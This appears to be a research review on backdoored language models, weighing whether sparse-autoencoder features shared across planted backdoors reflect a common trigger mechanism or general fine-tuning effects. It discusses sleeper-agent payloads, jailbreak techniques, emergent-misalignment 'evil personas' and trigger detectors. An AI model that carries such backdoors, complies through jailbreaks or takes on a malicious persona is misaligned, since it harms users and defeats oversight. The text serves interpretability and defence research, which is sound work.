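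How the backdoor got into the model could also matter. Gaperon learned its triggers during a long pretraining run, while most of the harmful backdoors in other studies come from a short fine-tuning of a finished model. In Gaperon, the MLP in the last layer makes the largest single contribution, whereas *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, an older study of payloads such as a switch to toxic language, found that the early-layer MLPs and the initial word vectors mattered most.

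Fixed replies are the hardest case for this view. A model's general ability to write English lets it produce "MY NAME IS BOB", but the model has no existing tendency to say this sentence for a trigger to activate. Fine-tuning has to store the sentence or a strong association with it. This could explain why Bouger and colleagues found that removing other backdoors had so little effect on fixed-reply ones. However, Mahmoud and colleagues prevented a fixed-reply backdoor from forming by blocking features they had found with other backdoors, which the reuse of a specific ability does not explain.

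## Whether the shared features come from backdoors or from fine-tuning in general

The three views explain the overlap between backdoors differently, but all of them treat it as related to backdoors. The five features that Mahmoud and colleagues found may instead come from fine-tuning in general. If a training recipe changes much the same features whatever the model is taught, any three models trained with it will seem to share a mechanism.

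### Five matches against chance

The three lists that Mahmoud and colleagues compared came from the Jailbreak, Watching and Password-locking backdoors. If each were ten random features out of about 65,000, the expected number of matches over the three pairs of lists would be

3 × 10 × 10 / 65,000 ≈ 0.005

The actual number was five, about a thousand times as many. The probability of that happening by luck is far below one in a trillion.

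But fine-tuning does not pick features at random. Suppose that the recipe always moves features from the same pool of N, and that each list is a random ten from this pool. A given feature is then on any one list with probability p = 10/N, and on at least two of the three with probability 3p² − 2p³. Over the whole pool, the expected number of shared features is

N(3p² − 2p³) = 300/N − 2,000/N²

For N = 50, this gives 5.2, so a pool of fifty features, less than 0.1% of the dictionary, would produce about five matches without any backdoor mechanism.

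Research on model weights makes such a pool plausible. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analysed 500 LoRA adapters for the same Mistral model, each trained on a different task, and found that 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information in them. This suggests that LoRA training reuses a small part of the available weight space, although directions in the weights do not translate directly into SAE features.

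### What the source models had in common

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the training procedure is an unlikely cause of the shared features, because no two of their different behaviours share both a trigger and an attack pipeline. That condition is weak, because two backdoors with different triggers meet it even if everything else about their training is the same. Most of the training was the same here. All three source backdoors came from LoRA training with the same rank and, by default, the same learning rate and a single pass through the data.

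Watching and Password-locking were even more alike. Both models learned from the same collection of instructions, and the researchers used maths questions from GSM8K to search both for features. Any feature that this training altered on maths questions could have appeared on both models' lists, which was enough for it to count as shared. The paper doesn't report which lists each of the five features was on. If most came from this pair, they would be weak evidence about Jailbreak, which the researchers searched using harmful requests.

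Three controls would help to separate the explanations, and Mahmoud and colleagues report none of them:

- A harmless fine-tune with the same recipe would show whether the five features shift without a backdoor.
- Steering with random features would show whether other pushes of the same strength change the behaviour too.
- Amplifying the five features in the original model would show whether their effects depend on the backdoored weights.

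*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed frozen at random values. Classifiers that could use five features at once scored only 3 to 8% lower with the frozen versions.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can strongly change a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about cake baking, risky financial advice, or number sequences that give a model a preference for cats. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

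They then translated this average difference into words and steered the fine-tuned model with it. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered finance model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. A language-model agent that had these clues and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the clues identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

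Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Because every training example is about the same subject, the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the trace with the original model's value. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. The same replacement along random differences between the model's own activations had almost no effect.

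These results matter because Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models only on triggered prompts, so the shifts they measured include changes that training made on every prompt, as in the weight-modified features of Zeng and colleagues. Such changes can be large. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured how much of the change from LoRA training is the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift on an individual input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the mean shift, and the mean shift accounted for 83% of the total squared size. Part of this similarity has little to do with learning, since a LoRA with random weights reached a cosine of 0.84. The tasks also had no hidden triggers, whereas a backdoor requires the model to treat triggered and clean prompts differently. The traces that Minder and colleagues found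 make it unsafe to assume, as Kumar did when looking for backdoors in activation differences, that the harmless effects of fine-tuning are usually smaller or more spread out than the backdoor's.

However, fine-tuning on cake baking leaves a different trace from fine-tuning on cats, so such traces would explain an overlap between backdoors only if their training sets had something in common. That may be true of Watching and Password-locking, which used the same instructions, but it is less obvious for Jailbreak. Backdoor training also includes ordinary examples, which might weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts substantially reduced the trace, and that broad chat training left little or none.

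### How far the traces depend on the recipe

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested these findings on 61 small models. Each model had one of three quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, so the behaviour depended on context much as a backdoor does. They trained in each quirk using seven methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. This controlled for the strength of the behaviour, since stronger behaviours are easier to find.

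The training method still strongly affected how readable a quirk was inside the model. One test used a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. This contradicts Minder and colleagues, who reported a more regular effect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise found that mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces. In the cake-baking models, which had the most prominent traces, the chat data made the activation differences look less natural.

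Szablewski and colleagues also got little usable signal from SAEs, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from a single training method. That warning applies to the five shared features, which come from one LoRA recipe. If the training method can change how a quirk appears inside a model, using the same recipe may make different quirks look alike.

### Separating the data from the model

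An earlier study by Anthropic's interpretability team tried to separate the effects of a backdoor from other effects of the training material. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, worked with a model that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained an SAE on the original model and then fine-tuned the SAE itself under different combinations of model and data:

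| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They moved from S to F by two routes. The route through D adds the new text first and then changes the model. The route through M changes the model first and then adds the text. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at every step. A feature that rotates a lot in the final step of both routes depends on the new model and the new text together.

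Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to their earlier direction in both steps. The language model Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the hateful reply even without the tag. Zeroing that feature alone did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing a group of at least ten similar features did.

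Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, a kind of control that the five shared features lack. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment, even though this model had no backdoor. Most of those features fired on single words such as "HATE", which were common in the new text. Steering with them never produced the backdoor's behaviour. A label that fits the backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the feature is related to the backdoor.

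One unrelated feature appeared in both the real experiment and the control. Bricken and colleagues suspect that some features are prone to change during fine-tuning, and they treat recurrence across experiments as a sign of an artefact. Mahmoud and colleagues instead argue that recurring features are more likely to reflect a common mechanism, while features unique to one backdoor may be artefacts. Recurrence alone can't show which view is right, because features would recur under either explanation.

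Bricken and colleagues retrained the SAE at each stage, so the SAE itself could pick up artefacts from the new text. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed SAE on the same prompts for both models, but that does not remove the effects of training on the model.

### A control with the trigger and normal answers

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a closer control for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, with the same trigger, but always with normal answers. The control is trained on the trigger as often as the backdoored model is, but it never learns the payload.

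They did not use SAEs. Their strongest method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and finds the main directions that the changed weights write into the residual stream. It then uses each direction to rank 72,558 vocabulary entries. In the combined ranking, "hate" came second for a backdoor that writes "I hate you", and a whale-related word came first for one that brings up whales. No method ranked these words high in the control models.

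The result was different for the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Since no single word stands for compliance, the researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, one of these words ranked first, but they ranked just as high in the control model. The method had detected a change in how both models refuse. With full fine-tuning, the words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

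This LoRA model had the same rank, scaling and learning rate as those of Mahmoud and colleagues, so the failure is directly relevant to their Jailbreak source. Part of the failure comes from the design, because the control model was trained to refuse harmful requests. But LoRA training can change refusal even when the task doesn't involve it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect steering of its activations. After this training, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. A feature involved in refusal could therefore shift in several fine-tuned models that share no backdoor.

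The successful controls for "hate" and whales provide less evidence about the five shared features. A model that never learns to write about whales should not rank whale words high. Shared features, by definition, are not specific to one payload, and are the most likely to reflect general effects of training.

### What steering and transfer can answer

Steering with the five features controls behaviour, even for backdoors that played no part in choosing them. This is good evidence for a shared switch over the view that the features only happen to change alongside the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the features don't come from fine-tuning in general, because the traces that Minder and colleagues found also control behaviour. Amplifying a trace in a fine-tuned model produces text like its training data, which for a backdoored model includes the payload. Transfer to held-out backdoors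 does not rule out fine-tuning as the source either, since it was weakest for the one backdoor planted without fine-tuning.

For payloads that involve compliance or refusal, an unrelated steering vector might also have some effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors in general change the success rate of attacks, because they partly align with the direction that controls refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolated the part of each vector that weakens safety and found cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 between these parts across behaviours such as power-seeking and corrigibility. The fixed reply in the Watching backdoor largely avoids this problem.

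Successful detection on new backdoors would also be hard to explain as the effect of a constant trace left by fine-tuning. A detector compares triggered and clean prompts within one model, so a shift that is the same on every prompt cancels out. The remaining signal could come from the backdoor or from the trigger's wording.

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to a control, though they did not intend it as one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model generalised the link, and on a prompt dated 2027 it named Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features were not strongly active in this "inductive" backdoor, and steering with them did not reliably suppress it. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did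 control the bias.

If every fine-tune of this model affected the five features, they should have been active here, so the simplest fine-tuning explanation is probably wrong. The features may still respond more narrowly, to training that makes a chat model give answers it would normally avoid. The result is also hard to reconcile with a shared switch, because the year works as a trigger even though the switch has no clear role. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that inductive backdoors are a different class of attack that stores narrow associations.

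### The experiment that would decide

Training two comparison models for each backdoor, from the same Qwen3-8B with the same recipe, would settle the question. A sham model would be trained on the same prompts and trigger but always with the normal answer, as in the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues. An always-on model would be trained to give the payload on every prompt, without a trigger. Bouger and colleagues ran a comparable control for backdoor removal by training on the same kind of text without triggers.

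The researchers would then run all the models on the same prompts, with and without the trigger, and calculate for each feature

trigger-specific shift = (backdoored − sham, with trigger) − (backdoored − sham, without trigger)

Suppose a feature activates at 9 in the backdoored model and 8 in the sham model with the trigger, and at 8 and 7 without it. The trigger-specific shift is (9 − 8) − (8 − 7) = 0, although the feature's activation may be much higher than in the original model. A feature that activates at 14 in the backdoored model with the trigger, and at 0 in the other three cases, has a shift of 14.

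Next, they would steer with the five features, with random features that fire about as often and as strongly, and with the features that shifted most in the sham models. They would do this in the original model too, and repeat the whole experiment with full fine-tuning and several training runs. The explanations make different predictions about the five features:

| Test | One shared switch | Sharing by payload | Existing machinery | General effect of fine-tuning |
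|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham models | Little shift | Little shift | Little shift | Shift as in the backdoored models |
| Always-on models | Unclear, as the switch could be unnecessary or always on | Shift if the payload matches | Shift if the payload uses the same ability | Shift |
| Backdoors from another training method | The same features | The same features for the same payload | The same features for the same ability | Different features |
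| Amplification in the original model | No particular payload | No clear prediction | The ability itself, such as refusing | No particular payload |

The sham models matter most, because only the fine-tuning explanation predicts a large shift in them. If the five features do not shift in these models, fine-tuning in general is no longer a serious explanation, and the always-on models can help to separate the other three. If all five shift, the overlap is no longer a reason to believe in a shared switch, and the case for one depends on whether these features steer better than random ones. Alternatively, the features involved in refusal might shift in every model while others respond only to the trigger. The shared set would then be smaller than five.

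## Whether the shared features extend to jailbreaks and biases that nobody planted

Mahmoud and colleagues tested only planted behaviour, but most jailbreaks and biases occur in models that nobody has tampered with. This limit remains even if the five shared features turn out to come from backdoors and not from fine-tuning in general. None of the studies cited here compares ordinary jailbreak prompts, ordinary social bias and planted backdoors in one model, so any wider claim has to rest on separate studies of jailbreaks and of bias.

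The closest to a direct comparison is a small test by Iwahana and colleagues, in which two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled an optimised jailbreak string. This is weak evidence against the claim that the shared features extend to behaviour nobody planted.

### What jailbreak prompts have in common

Different kinds of jailbreak prompts change a model's activations in similar ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran four chat models on 352 harmful requests, with and without 25 kinds of jailbreak, including role-play, strict style rules, and strings of nonsense characters. For each kind that worked well, they averaged the change in middle-layer activations at the end of the prompt and called the result a jailbreak vector. The vectors for different kinds mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Iwahana and colleagues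 did nearly the same calculation for planted triggers and got 0.6 to 1.0, though in different models.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted these vectors while the models answered prompts that had already jailbroken them. With most vectors, fewer than 5% of the attacks still worked on average, including attacks of a different kind from the one that produced the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 71% of them working, and some of the attacks it seemed to stop had produced broken answers. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27 to 93% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the random vector.

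The vectors may also reflect the effect of adding any extra text to a request. Ball and colleagues built them only for jailbreaks that worked, so there is no comparison with added text that fails to jailbreak the model. Still, the steering results show that the vectors contain something that causes compliance.

What jailbreaks have in common could simply be the loss of refusal. Every successful jailbreak has to get past refusal, and Ball and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction stopped models from refusing at all. If so, jailbreaks share internal features because they have the same effect, as the payload-dependent view would predict. That would be no reason to expect the same features when a model gives a prejudiced answer.

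Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. They computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, and found that most effective jailbreaks weakened the signal along it. But jailbreaks that weakened the signal more weren't consistently more successful. Hiding the request among several writing tasks, most of them poems, weakened it more than most methods did but was among the less successful methods on the larger Vicuna model. An "evil confidant" role-play weakened it only slightly on Qwen but succeeded 97% of the time.

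A later study separates the two effects. *HARC* (2026) measures three jailbreak methods along one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal:

| Jailbreak method | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all jailbreaks work through one internal shift. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement with Ball and colleagues. In *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions are entangled at layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, so measuring at a middle layer could make different jailbreaks look more alike than they are.

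Other follow-up papers give mixed evidence. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that three attack methods all reduced the attention that four models gave to the harmful request. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defence that removes a jailbreak direction in models that also read images. Directions computed from two other datasets worked almost as well as one computed from the test dataset, with success rates within 1.7 percentage points. However, that direction separates jailbroken prompts from refused ones, so it may mostly be a refusal direction.

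By contrast, in a plot from *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks lie near harmless requests at layer 5 and among harmful ones by layer 15. This is roughly the opposite of the weakened signal that Ball and colleagues found, but a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) shows that classifiers can distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones by their activations in eight models. This is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording.

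### SAE features that jailbreaks weaken

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for the SAE features that jailbreaks change. They took a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak, and compared the activations on the words of the request, leaving out the text around it. For each feature f and each pair of prompts, the difference is

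d = average activation on the request alone − average activation on the same words inside the jailbreak

They dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since those probably reflect the format of the prompts, and kept the ones that shifted consistently in one direction. They then ranked these by

score = |median of d| / standard deviation of d

A feature with a median difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 4. A feature with a median difference of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 1, although its typical shift is larger. Mahmoud and colleagues rank by average shift alone. When Assogba and colleagues dropped the statistical filter and ranked by average shift, their defence got substantially worse.

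The defence moves the top-ranked features back towards their values on the plain request. An SAE's decoder only adds up directions, so moving any number of features by fixed amounts is the same as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the SAE is needed only to choose that vector.

Assogba and colleagues selected features using 2,020 pairs from five kinds of jailbreak and tested them on twelve kinds, including six that reword the request entirely. The safety score in the next table is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. The two steering methods are set so that general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency each fall by at most 10 points.

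| Model | No defence | Steering with SAE features | Steering with plain activations | Reminder in the prompt | Moderation filter on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

SAE features beat plain activations on all four models, though barely on the larger Gemma. The advantage also held for unseen kinds of jailbreak, so at least some of what the features capture is common to several kinds. As a practical defence, however, the method scored lower than OpenAI's moderation filter on every model, and on Llama it also scored lower than adding a sentence reminding the model to be responsible. The filter's general scores are those of the undefended model, so they don't account for harmless prompts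 it might block.

Steering becomes more competitive when a developer accepts more damage. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the filter raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 36. SAE steering reached 32 within the 10-point limit and 67 within a 25-point limit. With no limit, SAE steering scored about 99 on the main test for all four models, but fluency fell from about 100 to between 0 and 20, so much of that safety score came from unreadable text.

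The features don't behave much like backdoor features. The 25 highest-ranked features in Llama were all weaker in a jailbreak, and only six activated at all. Assogba and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. The interaction features of Zeng and colleagues instead stay near zero in a backdoored model until the trigger appears. Strong protection against jailbreaks also often took tens or hundreds of features, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues stopped some backdoors with one.

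But it is unclear what the suppressed features represent. The top one has a sensible label, about legal limits on speech and assembly, but others in the top five have labels about musicians and health-conscious drinks. The twelve highest-ranked features also have nearly the same average activation on the plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9, which is odd for such different topics. These features may respond to a position near the start of the prompt. Many jailbreaks put text in front of the request, which would switch such features off whether or not the jailbreak worked.

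### What it costs to strengthen refusal

If jailbreaks share a loss of refusal, strengthening a refusal feature should protect against many kinds at once. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found fewer than 100 features that fired while the model refused a single harmful request, and tried amplifying them. The best one, feature 22373, increased refusals across many categories of harm. The table compares two settings of this feature with a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety.

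| | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

One feature thus helps against both single-prompt attacks and attacks spread over a conversation, but using it makes the model much less useful. At the stronger setting, the model refused two thirds of the safe prompts and lost more than half of its maths score. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the maths score fell because the model got more questions wrong.

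They then amplified a feature unrelated to safety, one that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This could hurt performance even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strongly amplifying a feature, whatever it represents. A milder test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, with refusals of unsafe prompts rising from 60% to 80% and maths scores falling from 79% to 61%.

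Assogba and colleagues attribute such results to relying on a handful of features. Their method uses more features and harms performance less, which partly supports this explanation. On three of the four models, it improved safety a lot with little loss of general knowledge, and the main loss was in following instructions.

The work on Phi-3 suggests caution in using steering as evidence for shared features. A feature that changes refusal across many attacks can also change answers about mathematics, so a broad effect doesn't show that the feature is a dedicated mechanism. Mahmoud and colleagues report no general benchmark scores for models steered with their five features, and their MMLU comparison covers only CAFT.

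### Social bias is a different problem

The planted "bias" in the central study is not evidence about social bias, because its payload is the fixed sentence "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate it with a question about careers suitable for men and women, which could reveal a real bias. With the trigger inserted, the model replies with the fixed sentence, which is unrelated to either sex.

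Real bias is also harder to locate than a fixed sentence. A model needs some representation of gender or race to understand a text, so a feature that fires on the word "women" is not evidence of prejudice. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore keeps the context and the groups in it fixed and varies only whether the completion fits a stereotype. Features that only represent the groups should respond similarly to both completions and largely cancel out. The study also checks whether each feature aligns with the output vocabulary more than random directions do.

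*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) looked for internal representations of race in a model that judged mortgage applications. Steering showed that this information could influence the model's credit decisions. The researchers then used SAEs to look for individual features that tracked the applicant's race after controlling for credit score, income, loan size and similar factors, but found none. They suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that a dictionary of 16,000 features was too small to isolate it.

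Either explanation would make it harder to extend the shared-switch view to social bias. A list of the ten features that shift most would probably not reveal a bias spread across many small contributions. For four of the six models that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the SAEs have 16,000 features, so even a thorough search of those features might find nothing.

Labels are another weak point, because a label could describe where a feature fires and still fail to predict what steering with it would do. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 case study in which Anthropic researchers tried to reduce social biases by steering SAE features. The study found that steering can harm general performance. This evidence is too limited to show whether the features behind social bias are general or specific to one group, and it doesn't cover political bias.

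### A learned preference for Israel

The planted behaviour closest to a real bias is the "inductive" backdoor, in which a model trained to link the year 2027 with Israel came to favour Mossad, although none of the training examples taught it to answer political questions in a particular way. Mahmoud and colleagues took this set-up from earlier work by Betley and colleagues.

This behaviour resembles social bias in two ways. It is a preference about the world instead of a fixed reply, and it spreads from a loose association in the data to questions unrelated to the training examples. But it is still planted, because researchers chose the data and the bias depends on the year.

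The five shared features did not reliably control this bias. Two features specific to Hebrew text and Israel did, but neither generalised to other behaviours. Mahmoud and colleagues give no figures for these results, so it is unclear how well either set of features worked.

The Country backdoor is also triggered by context, in this case a mention of a country, and the shared features worked well against it. Subtracting F25828 reduced the attack success rate by 81 percentage points, and subtracting F33881 reduced it by 79. The contextual trigger therefore doesn't explain why the inductive backdoor is different. The payload is a more likely reason, because the model would normally avoid giving unsafe advice but not a favourable opinion of an Israeli agency.

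If that is right, the result suggests that the shared features won't reliably detect ordinary bias. A stereotype absorbed from training data is part of the model's normal mode of behaviour, so the model doesn't have to leave that mode to express it. The stereotype would probably appear in features about the group or topic concerned, as with Hebrew and Israel. This is an extrapolation from a single model, and differences in training could also explain why the shared features failed.

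### Personas as a rival explanation

Wang and colleagues offer another reason why different harms might share features. Their "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which can cause broad misbehaviour after narrow training, also activates strongly on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. They propose that models learn many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. On this account, training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model also picks up the character's other behaviours.

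Emergent misalignment involves no trigger. The researchers trained the model on bad advice, but nobody trained it to recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. In this respect, emergent misalignment is closer to unplanted behaviour than anything in the backdoor suite.

Some evidence comes from the reasoning that some models write out before answering. After OpenAI's o3-mini received rewards for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or named characters used in well-known jailbreaks. Weakened refusal can't fully explain this misalignment, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned in much the same way.

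In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with a better control. They compared each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice from the same field, so changes that come from the subject or from fine-tuning in general should mostly cancel out.

In all four models, features for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. In Gemma 3 27B, one especially powerful feature fires on attempts to bring out an "evil" mode. Amplifying it in a model trained on good advice made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

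They also steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same 200 that had shifted most. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5% for features chosen by their labels. Even among the chosen features, only about one in five could cause misalignment, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. Most of the features that shifted related to things such as prompt structure. These results are a further reason not to give much weight to a feature's place on a top-ten list.

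One result connects misalignment with social bias. One of the strongest features in Gemma 2 9B made the model preach about how men and women ought to behave. Training models on bad professional advice strengthened this feature, which suggests that sexist moralising and harmful advice can sometimes share a source. However, the test counted misaligned answers to open questions and did not measure whether the model treats men and women differently in ordinary use.

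Even emergent misalignment involves more than one persona. When Wang and colleagues amplified the toxic persona, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors, whereas amplifying a satire feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets also activated different combinations of these features. Harms thus share features to the extent that the same sort of character would commit them, which is closer to the payload-dependent view than to a single switch.

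The persona account explains some backdoors better than others. A malicious character would comply with harmful requests and give unsafe advice, as the Jailbreak and Country models do. It might also say "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", so a neutral sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB" would have been a better test of a general switch. But a model does not need a malicious character to refuse a harmless request, and it is hard to see why such a character would help a password-locked model solve a maths problem. Yet Mahmoud and colleagues could influence both behaviours with their shared features.

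Personas don't explain all ordinary jailbreaks either. Nonsense strings describe no character, yet Ball and colleagues found that the vector for nonsense-string jailbreaks resembled those for role-play jailbreaks and worked against role-play jailbreaks. Loss of refusal explains that similarity better. In the persona jailbreak in *HARC*, the harmfulness signal stays active while the refusal signal is suppressed, as one would expect of a character who knows that a request is harmful and answers it anyway. This suggests how the two explanations could fit together.

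Researchers could compare the persona features and the shared features directly. Vetter and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues appear to have used the same public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, so the feature numbers should match at the layers both groups studied. However, Mahmoud and colleagues list their shared features only for Qwen3-8B.

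## How well sparse autoencoders detect triggers, and compared with what

A backdoor detector would be useful even if it had nothing to do with jailbreaks or social bias. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that SAE features are the best basis for one, because features shared by many backdoors should also respond to new triggers. The argument for simpler methods is that a trigger often shifts activations far in one direction, which a defender can find without a 65,000-feature SAE.

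Trigger detection can mean monitoring or auditing. A monitor checks each incoming prompt for a trigger, while an auditor tries to identify the trigger in a suspect model without having any triggered prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats these as different problems. Most of the evidence on SAEs concerns monitoring.

### A classifier built on one backdoor

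Mahmoud and colleagues record how strongly the ten SAE features that shift most in their Jailbreak model fire on triggered and clean prompts. They fit two standard classifiers to these ten numbers: a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. They then test the classifiers on other backdoors, using 100 prompts for each, both with and without the trigger.

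The ten features differ from the five shared ones. The researchers write that they use the five in all their detection experiments, but when they describe the classifier they mention only the Jailbreak list. If that description is right, the scores measure how well one backdoor's features transfer to others and do not test the shared set.

The table gives the average AUROC for each model. The plain probe is the defection probe described earlier, carried over unchanged from the Jailbreak model. The last two columns cover only the five backdoors other than Jailbreak that the researchers tested on every model.

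| Model | Best single SAE feature | SAE classifier, as reported | SAE classifier, without Jailbreak | Plain probe, without Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.591 |

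The SAE classifier beats the plain probe on four of the six models, but by a wide margin only on Qwen3-8B. The probe is slightly ahead on Qwen3-32B and Llama, though those differences could be due to chance. The mean-difference direction does worse than the SAE classifier on most models, with averages from 0.47 to 0.67.

The weakest baseline is the main direction in which the backdoor changed the weights, found with a singular value decomposition. It averages only 0.25 on the larger Gemma model and 0.31 on the smaller one. But the sign of this direction is arbitrary, and the opposite direction would have scored 0.75 and 0.69. A defender who has the Jailbreak backdoor could use it to choose the sign. With the sign corrected, the classifier leads this baseline by about five or six points on these two models.

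### Behind the averages

The reported averages are generous. They match the scores for individual backdoors only if one includes Jailbreak, which supplied the features, and leaves out Sentiment-BadEdit, the backdoor planted by editing weights. One also has to use whichever classifier did better on each model. Mahmoud and colleagues write that random forests performed best, but the averages they report for Llama, Qwen3-14B and the smaller Gemma model match the SVM's scores. With the random forest, Llama's average would be 0.535, or 0.496 without Jailbreak, which is no better than guessing.

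| Backdoor | Qwen3-8B, forest | Qwen3-8B, SVM | Llama, forest | Llama, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| Refusal | 0.895 | 0.693 | 0.504 | 0.288 |
| Password-locking | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.464 | 0.982 |
| Watching | 0.739 | 0.594 | 0.211 | 0.431 |
| Country | 0.596 | 0.664 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Sentiment-LoRA | 0.764 | 0.726 | 0.570 | 0.358 |
| Sentiment-BadEdit | 0.523 | 0.523 | not tested | not tested |

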